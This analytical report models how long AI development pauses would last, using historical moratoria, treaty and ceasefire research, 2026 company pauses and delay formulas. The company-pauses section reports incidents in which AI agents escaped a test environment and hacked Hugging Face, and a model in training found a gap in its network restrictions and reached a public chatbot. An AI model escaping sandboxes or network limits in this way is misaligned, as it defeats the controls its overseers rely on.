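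Berg later recalled that scientists had all observed the pause, although nobody was inspecting their laboratories. A well-known breach came later, under the rules that replaced the pause. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted they had used a plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, before the NIH had certified it. They were racing other groups to clone the insulin gene, and by then the work had commercial prospects.

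In October 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government adopted a system for reviewing such projects one by one.

Much of the restricted work had restarted by then. The pause stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them continue. It also let the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance go on with experiments on bat coronaviruses because it judged that they fell outside the pause, a decision critics have disputed ever since. The pause never covered privately funded or foreign laboratories. It did not collapse through open defection, but it caused less delay than its 38 months suggest because the NIH exempted almost half of the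 stopped projects.

The stated length of a pause can be a poor guide to how long it lasts. In a smaller pause, announced in January 2012, a group of influenza researchers said they would stop experiments on the transmissibility of bird flu for 60 days, but they did not resume until a year later.

### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to review the decision by 1990 but set no expiry date, so the limits stay at zero until three-quarters of the voting members agree to change them.

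The moratorium on commercial whaling has survived partly because countries could leave it without ending it. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union lodged objections, which exempted them, and continued commercial whaling until the late 1980s. Japan dropped its objection under American pressure, then caught whales under an exception for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic program did not qualify. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

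Some whalers also broke the rules in secret. Scott Baker and Stephen Palumbi bought whale meat in Japanese shops in 1993, tested its DNA, and found species that nobody could legally have hunted for sale.

The whaling moratorium can fairly be described as still in force, since most countries obey it and the remaining whalers take far fewer animals than the industry did at its height. Killing a few hundred whales a year doesn't force other countries to start whaling. But an AI pause would probably be over if one country opted out as Norway has from the whaling moratorium, because that country's training of frontier models might well force its rivals to resume.

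### Counting replacements correctly

The two moratoria that were replaced count as censored, as does the whaling moratorium, which is still in force. The recombinant DNA pause therefore counts as seven months without a collapse and nothing after that, because excluding it entirely would lose those seven months of data.

If the hazard is constant, its best estimate is the number of collapses divided by the total time observed. The four moratoria were in force for a total of 47.5 years and one collapsed, so the estimate is 1/47.5, or about 0.021 per year. Wrongly counting the two replacements as collapses would triple the estimate to 0.063.

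Counting replacements as collapses also distorts the survival curve, even if the hazard is not constant. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the curve at each collapse by the share of cases still under observation that did not collapse. The nuclear moratorium was one of three cases still under observation at the age when it collapsed, so the estimated chance of lasting four years is 2/3. If replacements are counted as collapses, the estimate falls to 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 25 percent.

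Choices about whaling matter even more. These estimates are illustrations and assume a constant hazard throughout:

| Coding | Collapses | Years observed | Hazard per year | Average life of a five-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements censored | 1 | 47.5 | 0.021 | 4.7 years |
| Replacements as collapses | 3 | 47.5 | 0.063 | 4.3 years |
| Replacements censored, no whaling | 1 | 6.6 | 0.15 | 3.5 years |
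| Replacements as collapses, no whaling | 3 | 6.6 | 0.45 | 2.0 years |
| Replacements censored, whaling collapsed in 1993 | 2 | 14.1 | 0.14 | 3.6 years |

Censoring assumes that the replaced pauses were no closer to collapse than the others. That is doubtful for the gain-of-function pause, which had a growing list of exemptions. In the worst case, both biology pauses would have collapsed a day later if they had not been replaced, and the higher figures in the second row would be right. That row is therefore useful as an upper estimate, but it is not the observed rate of collapse.

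### Ceasefires and alliances

Researchers who study war have much larger samples. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) measured how long peace lasted after roughly four dozen ceasefires between states following the Second World War, before the same two countries fought again. She treated as censored any case where peace still held when her data ended. She fitted a Weibull curve and found that the hazard of renewed war fell the longer peace lasted.

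Peace lasted longer when agreements included demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees from outside powers, peacekeepers, or joint commissions for settling disputes. Enemies who already expect peace to last may accept such terms more readily, so Fortna also accounted for how costly and decisive the wars had been. The finding on joint commissions supports the complaint that *AI 2040* lacks procedures for deciding what counts as a violation.

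Werner and Yuen (2005) found in *Making and Keeping Peace* that ceasefires brought about by outside pressure were significantly more likely to fail, even after controlling for the terms of the agreement. An AI pause that one power pressed on another might be fragile for the same reason, even if its inspections were good.

Like a pause, many alliances have a stated term, and some end early. Leeds and Savun (2007), in *Terminating Alliances*, studied two-country alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. They distinguished alliances that a member broke from those that expired or had served their purpose, which matches the distinction between a pause's collapse and its planned expiry. Members were more likely to break an alliance after a change in their international power, their domestic political institutions or their outside alliances.

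That result is more relevant to why agreements collapse than to the shape of the survival curve, but it makes it harder to assume that an AI pause would become less likely to collapse with age, as ceasefires do. A ceasefire can become safer over time if armies demobilize and borders settle. During an AI pause, compute may keep growing, which would keep changing the parties' relative power. The hazard among ceasefires may also fall because weak ones collapse early, rather than because individual ceasefires grow stronger.

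### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies have recently started to pause parts of their own work. All the pauses so far have been short, and each has covered only some of a company's training.

| Company and work | Stated length | Time in force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced afterward | Two weeks | Over |
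| OpenAI, its largest planned training run | Until new safeguards were in place | At least ten days, to 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI, training and tool use of its most capable models | Until it had verified a repair and tested further | 11 days, to 1 October | Over |
| Anthropic, pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Since November | In force |

The first two pauses followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made them public on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Smaller-scale training and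 evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. According to Shepparton News, OpenAI did not reply to questions about when the two weeks began.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

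We can't learn much about collapse from a pause that a company announces only after it ends. If OpenAI had planned a four-week pause and given up after two weeks, outsiders would have seen the same two-week pause. Companies may also be less willing to publicize pauses that went badly, so the ones we hear about probably seem more durable than the rest.

The September pause was broader, and OpenAI stated its terms while the pause was in force. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that the pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was repaired and tried harder to break its own defenses. OpenAI also decided never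 to resume training the model involved.

In those tests, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the length of the pause at 11 days. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone relying on public announcements would have recorded a pause of 33 days instead of 11.

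OpenAI says it met its conditions, so the pause was not a collapse. It was closer to a replacement, because stricter rules remained after it ended. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described frontier training without live internet access and a safety review before a model moves to each new stage.

Anthropic postponed training without such a trigger. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in mid-August the company said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its safeguards. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company acted "proactively" to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights,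 the numbers that make up a trained model. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay was still in force on 3 December, when *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic's existing products were unaffected. More than 100 technical employees are moving to work such as alignment. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, that Amodei concedes this will make up for some of the lost time, and that he says Anthropic will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

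techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule or will see when pretraining starts. The critic still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there would be legally risky. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that Anthropic might have reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replies that an employee would probably expose the pause if it were a cover for racing ahead.

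The bigger problem is that a company can end this kind of pause whenever it decides it has met its own conditions. If Anthropic started in January with weaker security than it had intended, it could still describe the delay as complete. A collapse hazard is well defined only if someone outside the pausing company can judge whether the pause ended early.

No known company pause has collapsed, but the four add up to only about ten weeks, even if Anthropic's began on 1 November. If such pauses collapsed at a constant rate of 5 per year, there would be about a 39 percent chance of seeing no collapse in that time. We therefore can't tell from this record whether company pauses are sturdy or very fragile.

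### How closely the cases resemble an AI pause

The nuclear test moratorium depended on three governments, and the pause in gain-of-function funding depended on one. A pause on frontier AI needs at least the United States and China, and more countries as chips spread. Each additional party that could end the pause alone raises the risk of collapse. The whaling moratorium has outlasted the others despite having dozens of parties, but only because a single defector can't end it.

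Violations were also easier to see in the cases that involved rival states. Fallout from an atmospheric test drifts across borders, and seismometers pick up large underground explosions. A secret training run in a small data center leaves fewer traces. Recombinant DNA experiments were just as easy to hide, and scientists complied anyway, so a moratorium can hold even when violations are hard to see. But scientists who hoped to publish had little to gain from secretly running an experiment during a seven-month moratorium.

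Commercial pressure is the clearest difference between the Asilomar pause and one on AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Asilomar as a success but argues that, while scientific rivals may restrain themselves, commercial rivals rarely do. In 1974 there was hardly a biotechnology industry to object. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News.

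The company pauses are some evidence against the pessimistic view, since two direct competitors each gave up training time without a law requiring it. But they chose the scope themselves and kept selling their existing products. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, the month pretraining was originally due to start. The pauses show that companies will accept a delay of weeks in future models, but not that they would accept a delay of years or a halt that cut into current sales.

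The ability to resume may grow during an AI pause, though historical cases vary. Whaling became harder to restart as companies scrapped ships and customers lost the taste for whale meat, although recovering whale stocks had the opposite effect. When nuclear testing paused, the laboratories stayed open and their designers kept working. An AI pause that let companies keep buying chips and hiring researchers would be much more like the pause in nuclear testing.

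The nuclear test moratorium is the closest match to an AI pause. It was between military rivals, each feared the other would improve the technology, and research continued during the halt. It is also the only one of the four that collapsed. That is a reason to give little weight to the estimate of 0.021 per year, which depends mostly on four decades of the whaling moratorium.

### Why four cases can't fix a curve

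Because the data include only one collapse, even the average hazard is extremely uncertain. Without whaling, the standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.84 per year. The average length of a five-year pause could therefore be anywhere from 1.2 years to almost the full five. The interval accounts only for chance variation, and it assumes the cases are comparable and the hazard is constant.

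The shape is even harder to estimate. If we fit Weibull curves to all four cases, choosing the best value of a for each value of k, a falling hazard (k = 0.5) makes the record about eight times as probable as a rising hazard (k = 2) does. If we leave out whaling, the rising hazard makes the record about four times as probable as the falling one does. Whether pauses seem to strengthen or weaken with age therefore depends on whether we include whaling.

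The coding of the one collapse is also debatable. Eisenhower's formal commitment ran out at the end of 1959, so on a strict legal reading the nuclear moratorium might count as a planned expiry followed by twenty months of voluntary restraint. The sample would then contain no collapses, and the estimated hazard would be zero.

The estimated hazard also depends on which cases are included. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had all stopped testing nuclear weapons by the end of 1996, and none openly resumed for more than 25 years. Adding 25 years of that halt as a fifth, censored case would lower the estimate from 0.021 to 0.014 per year. Pauses that failed within days may never have been recorded, which would bias any such list toward durable ones.

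Adding more cases would improve the hazard estimate only slowly. If the hazard is constant, the estimate's relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of collapses observed, so an error of 20 percent requires about 25 collapses. If the hazard were 0.3 per year, researchers would need to observe about 32 comparable five-year pauses to expect 25 collapses.

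## When asking for a longer pause changes its chance of lasting

The expected delays calculated so far assume that a pause begins and that its planned length doesn't affect its hazard. Both assumptions favor long pauses. A government that would accept a two-year pause might refuse a ten-year one, and a company that would sit out two years might spend heavily to get a ten-year pause repealed. Asking for a longer pause can therefore reduce the expected delay. Nobody has measured these effects for an AI pause, so the probabilities and hazards below are illustrative.

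### The chance of adoption

Let a(L) be the chance that the parties adopt a pause of nominal length L. If they refuse, the proposal produces no delay, so its expected delay is

a(L) × D(L).

Suppose for now that length affects adoption but not the hazard. Lengthening the demand raises D(L) at the rate S(L) and lowers a(L). The product keeps rising as long as

S(L) / D(L) > −a′(L) / a(L).

The left side is the proportional gain in expected delay per added year, and the right side is the proportional loss of adoption chance. At a constant hazard, the left side equals h / (exp(hL) − 1). With a hazard of 0.3, it falls quickly:

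| Nominal length | Largest loss of adoption chance worth accepting, as a yearly rate | For one added month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 86% | 6.6% |
| 2 years | 36% | 2.9% |
| 3 years | 21% | 1.7% |
| 5 years | 9% | 0.7% |
| 10 years | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The yearly figures are rates at a single point, so they overstate what a whole extra year is worth. If a one-year pause had a 50 percent chance of adoption, a two-year demand would do better with any chance above 29 percent. If a five-year pause had a 50 percent chance, a six-year demand would need a chance above 46.5 percent to do better.

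If each added year reduces the chance of adoption by the same proportion c, the best length is ln(1 + h/c) / h. The table gives this length in years.

| Adoption chance lost per added year (c) | Hazard 0.1 | Hazard 0.3 | Hazard 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 4.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The hazard greatly affects the best length to ask for when adoption falls slowly with length, but hardly affects it when adoption falls steeply. In the steep case, people who disagree about how long pauses last could still agree on what to ask for. In the middle case, with a hazard of 0.3 and a 20 percent loss of adoption per added year, asking for two years instead of three loses 7 percent of the achievable delay, asking for five loses 12 percent, and asking for ten loses 61 percent.

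The real a(L) probably has steps, for example at the length where a pause would outlast the term of the president who signs it. Buisseret and Bernhardt's *Re-election and Renegotiation* models negotiations in which one government may lose the next election and its successor may not honor the deal. A partner who expects that has less reason to make concessions in return for the later years.

Treaty research gives some reason to expect a(L) to fall. Barbara Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, argues that states may refuse to commit at all if they expect circumstances to change what they gain from an agreement. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* makes the related argument that a state expecting to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts terms that make it hard to leave. A country that was behind in AI chips but catching up might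 therefore agree to a two-year pause but refuse a ten-year one.

Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one when it would be useful. Asking for a long pause first could then make a second one less likely to be adopted. Polls don't establish how steeply the chance of adoption falls as the proposed pause gets longer. Finke finds public support for limiting AI plausible in the United States and Britain, but that doesn't show how much of that support would remain if the limit lasted longer.

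### When the hazard grows with the demand

Now suppose the parties will adopt whatever length the negotiators choose, but longer pauses provoke more opposition from the first day. Let the hazard be

h = 0.1 + 0.05L.

The hazard stays constant during any one pause but is higher for pauses with longer terms. The last column shows what negotiators would expect if they estimated the hazard from one-year pauses and assumed it applied to every length.

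| Nominal length | Hazard, per year | Chance of running the full term | Expected delay, years | Expected delay if the hazard stayed at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.15 | 86% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 2 years | 0.20 | 67% | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| 3 years | 0.25 | 47% | 2.11 | 2.42 |
| 5 years | 0.35 | 17% | 2.36 | 3.52 |
| 7 years | 0.45 | 4% | 2.13 | 4.33 |
| 10 years | 0.60 | 0.2% | 1.66 | 5.18 |

Expected delay peaks at 2.37 years, when the nominal length of the pause is about 4.7 years. A ten-year pause lasts no longer on average than a two-year one. Negotiators who relied on experience with one-year pauses would expect a ten-year pause to last more than five years, but on average it would last less than two.

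The peak exists because a higher hazard affects the whole pause, while an extension only adds time at the end. Writing h′ for the increase in hazard per added year, a longer demand helps while

exp(−hL) > h′ × [1 − (1 + hL) exp(−hL)] / h².

The left side is the usual strip at the edge of the survival curve, and the right side is the delay lost from all the earlier years. At two years, the strip adds 0.67 years of delay per added year and the loss is 0.08. At five years, the strip adds 0.17 and the loss is 0.21, so the demand is already slightly too long. At ten years, the strip adds almost nothing, and asking for an eleventh year would shorten the expected delay by about seven weeks.

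The best length depends on how much each added year raises the hazard. If each year raised it by 0.02 instead of 0.05, the best length would be about seven years and the expected delay 3.4 years. If each year raised it by 0.1, the best length would be 3.4 years and the expected delay 1.8 years. In all three cases, missing the best length by six months in either direction barely reduces the expected delay.

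Asking for a longer pause can also lower both its chance of being adopted and its chance of lasting. With the hazard in the table, if each added year cuts the chance of adoption by 10 percent, the best length to ask for is about three and a half years.

Asking for a longer pause may not raise the hazard. A company facing a ten-year pause might dismiss its pretraining team and find other business, while one facing an eighteen-month pause would keep the team together and lobby for an early restart. If a ten-year term lowered the hazard from 0.3 to 0.2 a year, the pause would last 4.3 years on average instead of 3.2. Whether a longer term raises or lowers the hazard may therefore depend on the first year or so, when companies decide whether to fight the pause or adapt to it.

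### Renewable terms

Negotiators who want five years but fear the reaction could ask for one year, renewable four times. Suppose the parties renew with probability r at the end of each year, and the collapse hazard is the same throughout. To reach its second year, the pause must survive the first and win a renewal, which has probability

q = r × exp(−h).

The expected delay over at most n one-year terms is then

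D(1) × (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹).

A single n-year pause is the case where r equals 1, its highest possible value. So at the same hazard, a series of one-year terms is at most as likely to last n years as a single n-year term.

With a hazard of 0.3 per year and a 90 percent chance of each renewal, the chance q that a pause survives a year and is renewed is 0.67. Five one-year terms then last 2.25 years on average, about four months less than the 2.59 years for a single five-year term. Most of the difference comes from the later years, which need several renewals in a row. With an 80 percent chance of each renewal, the average for the one-year terms falls to 1.97 years.

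Renewable terms can still do better if they lower the hazard or raise the chance of adoption. In the 90 percent example, they match the single term if the hazard falls from 0.30 to about 0.22, perhaps because the parties use the first year to improve inspections. They also match it if they have a 58 percent chance of adoption and a five-year demand has a 50 percent chance.

Renewal looks much better if opposition grows with the length demanded, as in the previous table. Each one-year term then has a hazard of 0.15, and a pause of up to five such terms lasts 2.97 years on average, compared with 2.36 for a single five-year term. The renewable pause lasts longer on average as long as the chance of each renewal is above 76 percent. But this assumes that opponents respond only to the stated term. If everyone expects renewals, opponents may fight the first one-year term as hard as they would fight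 a five-year one. The hazard would then be 0.35, and the renewable pause would last 2.07 years on average, less than the single term.

### Waiting for a condition

A pause can also end when somebody meets a condition, such as showing that developers can control more capable systems. Bostrom compares fixed launch dates for superintelligence with a policy that allows a quick launch if safety tests go well and a longer wait if they don't.

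Suppose a conditional pause ends when researchers meet a set condition. They have the same chance of meeting it each year until they succeed, and would take five years on average. With a collapse hazard of 0.3 per year, the pause lasts two years on average, and there is a 40 percent chance that they meet the condition before it collapses. A fixed pause of about three years has the same average length but only a 31 percent chance of lasting until the research is done. The conditional pause does better because it ends as soon as the condition is met and doesn't expire before then.

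| Form of the pause, at a hazard of 0.3 | Average time in force, years | Adoption chance needed to match a five-year pause with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed five years | 2.59 | 50% |
| Five one-year terms, 90% chance of each renewal | 2.25 | 58% |
| Until a condition is met, five years away on average | 2.00 | 65% |
| No end date | 3.33 | 39% |

The last column values time alone, which is unfair to the conditional pause because it ends early mainly when its purpose has been achieved.

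In practice, it is hard to write a condition for a restart that nobody can game. Finke expects companies to work toward meeting it whether or not they reduce the danger. Opponents of a restart could try to keep it from being met. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, they could cause an accident.

Even a test run honestly can mislead. Finke describes a system that paid testers attacked for 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful output on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A pause that ended because the system passed the first test would have ended too soon.

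If the condition for ending a pause is hard to meet, the pause could last too long. One condition Finke considers is the creation of a single global AI project. If a particular country had to join before the pause could end, it could prolong the pause by staying out.

### Why governments sign short treaties

In a random sample of agreements covering economics, the environment, human rights and security, Koremenos found that states are more likely to limit how long an agreement lasts when they are more uncertain about the future and more averse to risk, and less likely when renegotiating is costly. Her earlier paper, *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, explains this with a model in which the parties don't know how the gains will be divided but learn from experience, so they agree for a limited time and revise the terms later.

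The best example in Koremenos (2019), *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which raised prices by giving each exporter a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. A limited term let them all sign. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably have refused an indefinite agreement, since it joined only to stabilize Latin American economies during the Cold War.

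An AI agreement faces a similar problem, because the parties' shares of the world's compute would shift during a long pause, and limits that looked fair at the start might not look fair six years later. A renewal every few years would let the parties adjust the limits before the disadvantaged side withdrew. Koremenos (2016), in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law*, argues that uncertainty is a major cause of broken agreements, so those designed to accommodate it are less likely to fail. If so, a shorter term would lower the hazard of collapse, as it must for renewable pauses to do better than one long pause.

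The comparison with coffee has limits. Exporters could have restored the quotas a year after talks broke down at a modest cost, but somebody might use a year without an AI pause to build the system the pause was meant to prevent. Noisy outcomes also weaken the case for renegotiation in Koremenos's model, and the parties might learn very little from a year or two of a pause about who was gaining from it. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* attributes part of the choice between limited and indefinite terms to the existing legal and institutional setting rather than to uncertainty.

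Koremenos also warns against judging commitment by duration. An earlier study counted every agreement that dropped off the official American list as a failure, including those that had reached their planned end. Indefinite treaties can last because they require little of their members. She argues that the coffee agreements required more of the United States than the open-ended convention against racial discrimination did. The long life of such treaties is therefore weak evidence that an open-ended ban on frontier training would last.

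### What a known end date can undo

If both sides know the last day of a pause, neither can lose any future cooperation by cheating on that day, so each may as well cheat. Knowing this, neither has much reason to comply on the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Game theorists call this unraveling. People in experiments and governments in practice often cooperate for longer than the argument predicts, but a firm end date still removes one reason to comply.

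An uncertain renewal can restore it. In Gan's example, a country gets 3.2 from cheating successfully, 2.5 from a joint pause and 1.0 from a race. As an illustration, treat these as payoffs per term and suppose that one violation leads to a race from then on. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 / (1 − r) ≥ 3.2 + 1.0 × r / (1 − r),

where r is now the chance that there will be another term at all. This requires r to be at least 0.32. A 90 percent chance of renewal and a 74 percent chance of surviving the year together give 0.67, which is comfortably enough. The argument fails if a single violation can be decisive, because the other side then gets no later term in which to retaliate.

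Finke points out that developers who are confident a pause will lapse can spend its last months preparing to restart. The agreement might then need extra rules against preparation, and these are harder to enforce. Lobbyists would also know from the expiry date exactly when to press governments not to renew.

These effects are larger when a pause has frequent end dates. Suppose the hazard doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 per year during the last six months of every term. A single five-year pause loses about three days of expected delay, because most pauses of that length collapse before the last six months begin. Five one-year terms have the higher hazard for half their length. With a 90 percent chance of each renewal, the doubling reduces their expected delay from 2.25 years to 1.84.

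Short terms can also discourage investment. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) studies climate treaties that limit emissions but cannot specify how much each country invests in clean technology. A country that invests heavily can cut emissions more cheaply, so the others will ask it for deeper cuts at the next negotiation. Countries expect this and invest less, which economists call a hold-up problem.

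A long agreement reduces the hold-up problem by postponing the next negotiation. In the model, only large coalitions commit to long agreements, which gives countries a reason to join. If too many stay out, the rest sign a short agreement and everyone faces the hold-up problem sooner. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) found that this depends on the technology, because countries underinvest in the last period of a contract only in technology that takes a long time to pay off. If a cheap technology pays off quickly, the hold-up problem stops mattering and large coalitions no longer form.

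For an AI pause, the slow investment might be chips that inspectors can monitor securely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that these would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months. Governments under a one-year agreement would have little reason to start on the better version. If a country opened its data centers early, its rivals might also ask for more access at the next renewal.

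Large coalitions have another reason to prefer long terms. The conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a pause by the United States and China alone would last only until the next closest country caught up, probably a couple of years. Until more countries joined, the two would gain little by promising each other a ten-year pause.

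### MIRI's draft and other pauses without an end date

That proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Its draft treaty is of "unlimited duration." MIRI intends the halt to last until developers can proceed safely, but the duration clause contains no criteria for ending it.

The draft provides for a review conference after three years and every three years after that. The treaty continues if the conference decides nothing, so it doesn't need to be renewed. Amendments need a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Continuing by default can make a pause much more likely to last. Suppose each of the two governments independently has a 90 percent chance of wanting to continue. A pause that lapses unless both renew it then has an 81 percent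 chance of continuing, compared with 99 percent for one that continues unless both agree to end it.

Under the draft, either country could still withdraw on its own, with 12 months' notice, if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. This condition is common in arms control treaties. Finke's proposal requires four months' notice, less than most agreements in a sample of 86 international agreements. The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) requires six months.

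Requiring notice before withdrawal adds more time to a pause without an end date, because the pause can't expire during the notice period. In the best case, where every collapse is a lawful withdrawal, MIRI's clause would add a year to the average duration, raising it from 3.33 years to 4.33 at a hazard of 0.3 per year.

MIRI's draft also requires much more of a country that leaves. During its year of notice, the country must hand its larger clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment to the Council's control, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it can still face "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence. These can include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The Council may also limit yearly chip production, so that a country that leaves has fewer chips to race with.

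If a smaller country left on these terms, the pause could continue without it. The clause would probably do less to restrain the United States or China, since a great power that had decided to race would be unlikely to give up its chips first. The draft's commentary acknowledges this difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

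These barriers could lower the hazard by making exit unattractive, or raise it by pushing a dissatisfied country into secret violations. They probably lower the chance of adoption, because a government that signs gives up its chips if it later changes its mind. The paper acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. It proposes that the United States and China start with joint declarations and information sharing, and agree to binding limits only after they have tested ways of verifying them.

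Leaving out the exit clause wouldn't guarantee a permanent pause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all agree, and a country can sometimes withdraw after an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories.

A treaty can also set a minimum term but no fixed end date. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 bound its members for about 14 years, after which any of them could end it with two years' notice. The Paris climate agreement allowed no withdrawal in its first three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but these rules kept it in until November 2020, and it rejoined 107 days later. A similar rule could keep an AI pause in force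 until a government that opposed it left office, if that government obeyed the rule.

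## How much of the calendar delay remains after compute and algorithms advance

A pause that lasts twelve months may delay a later AI capability by much less than that. Chipmakers keep producing chips during the pause and some research continues, so developers restart with more compute and better algorithms than they had when they stopped. The effective delay is the length of the pause minus the time they make up afterward.

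### How developers make up lost time

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much of the calendar delay remains. Its model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan uses a figure of 18 months for this period at full speed, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

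Progress speeds up as AI gets better at helping with research and as compute adds research capacity. As in *Agreements Have a Clock*, compute doubles every six months and quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles once a year. The compute growth rate comes from a 2022 study of AI training since the early 2010s.

During a complete pause, capability stands still while capacity keeps growing. Reaching the final capability takes the same accumulated capacity with or without the pause. The help from AI doesn't change this, since the developer passes through the same capability levels either way and gets the same help at each. If capacity starts at 1 and grows at rate g, an unpaused developer that finishes at time T₀ has accumulated

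(exp(gT₀) − 1) / g.

A developer that pauses from the start until time d and finishes at time T has accumulated

(exp(gT) − exp(gd)) / g.

Setting the two equal gives the new finishing date:

T = (1/g) ln(exp(gT₀) + exp(gd) − 1).

Subtracting T₀ gives the effective delay,

e(d) = (1/g) ln(1 + (exp(gd) − 1) exp(−gT₀)),

which is the equation in Gan's appendix. When capacity doubles yearly, g is ln 2, or about 0.69 per year. A 12-month pause then moves the finish from month 18 to month 23.2, an effective delay of 5.2 months.

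| Months in force | Development time after the restart, months | Effective delay, months | Share of the pause that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.4 | 2.4 | 39% |
| 12 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 44% |
| 24 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 52% |
| 36 | 3.6 | 21.6 | 60% |
| 60 | 1.0 | 43.0 | 72% |

On these assumptions, a complete pause would have to last 23 months to gain one of the extra years Amodei hopes for, and 39 months to gain two.

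If a capability is 18 months away and a pause keeps everyone from building it for 60 months, the effective delay is at least 42 months, however many chips accumulate, because developers can't make up more than the 18 months the work would have taken. A one-year pause has no such minimum, so its effective delay depends much more on the model's assumptions.

One of those assumptions is how much extra compute speeds up research. If quadrupling compute also quadrupled the speed of research, a one-year pause would delay the endpoint by 2.8 months. If it raised the speed by about 40 percent, the delay would be 7.6 months. For a five-year pause, the delay ranges only from 42 to 46 months.

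The last row of the table is also hard to take literally. More chips can't speed up every experiment, so developers probably couldn't finish 18 months of work in one month. If the work took at least six months after the restart, a five-year pause would delay the endpoint by at least 48 months instead of 43.

### Near and distant capabilities

A pause delays nearby capabilities more than distant ones, because developers have less time to catch up before reaching the nearby ones. The formula works for any milestone if T₀ is the time it would have taken to reach without a pause. The figures below are in months.

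| Time to the capability when the pause begins | Delay from a 12-month pause | Delay from a 60-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| About to arrive | 12.0 | 60.0 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 54.2 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 48.5 |
| 18 | 5.2 | 43.0 |
| 36 | 2.0 | 27.4 |

A six-month pause, the length the 2023 open letter requested, would delay a capability three years away by less than a month if capacity kept doubling every year, including during the pause.

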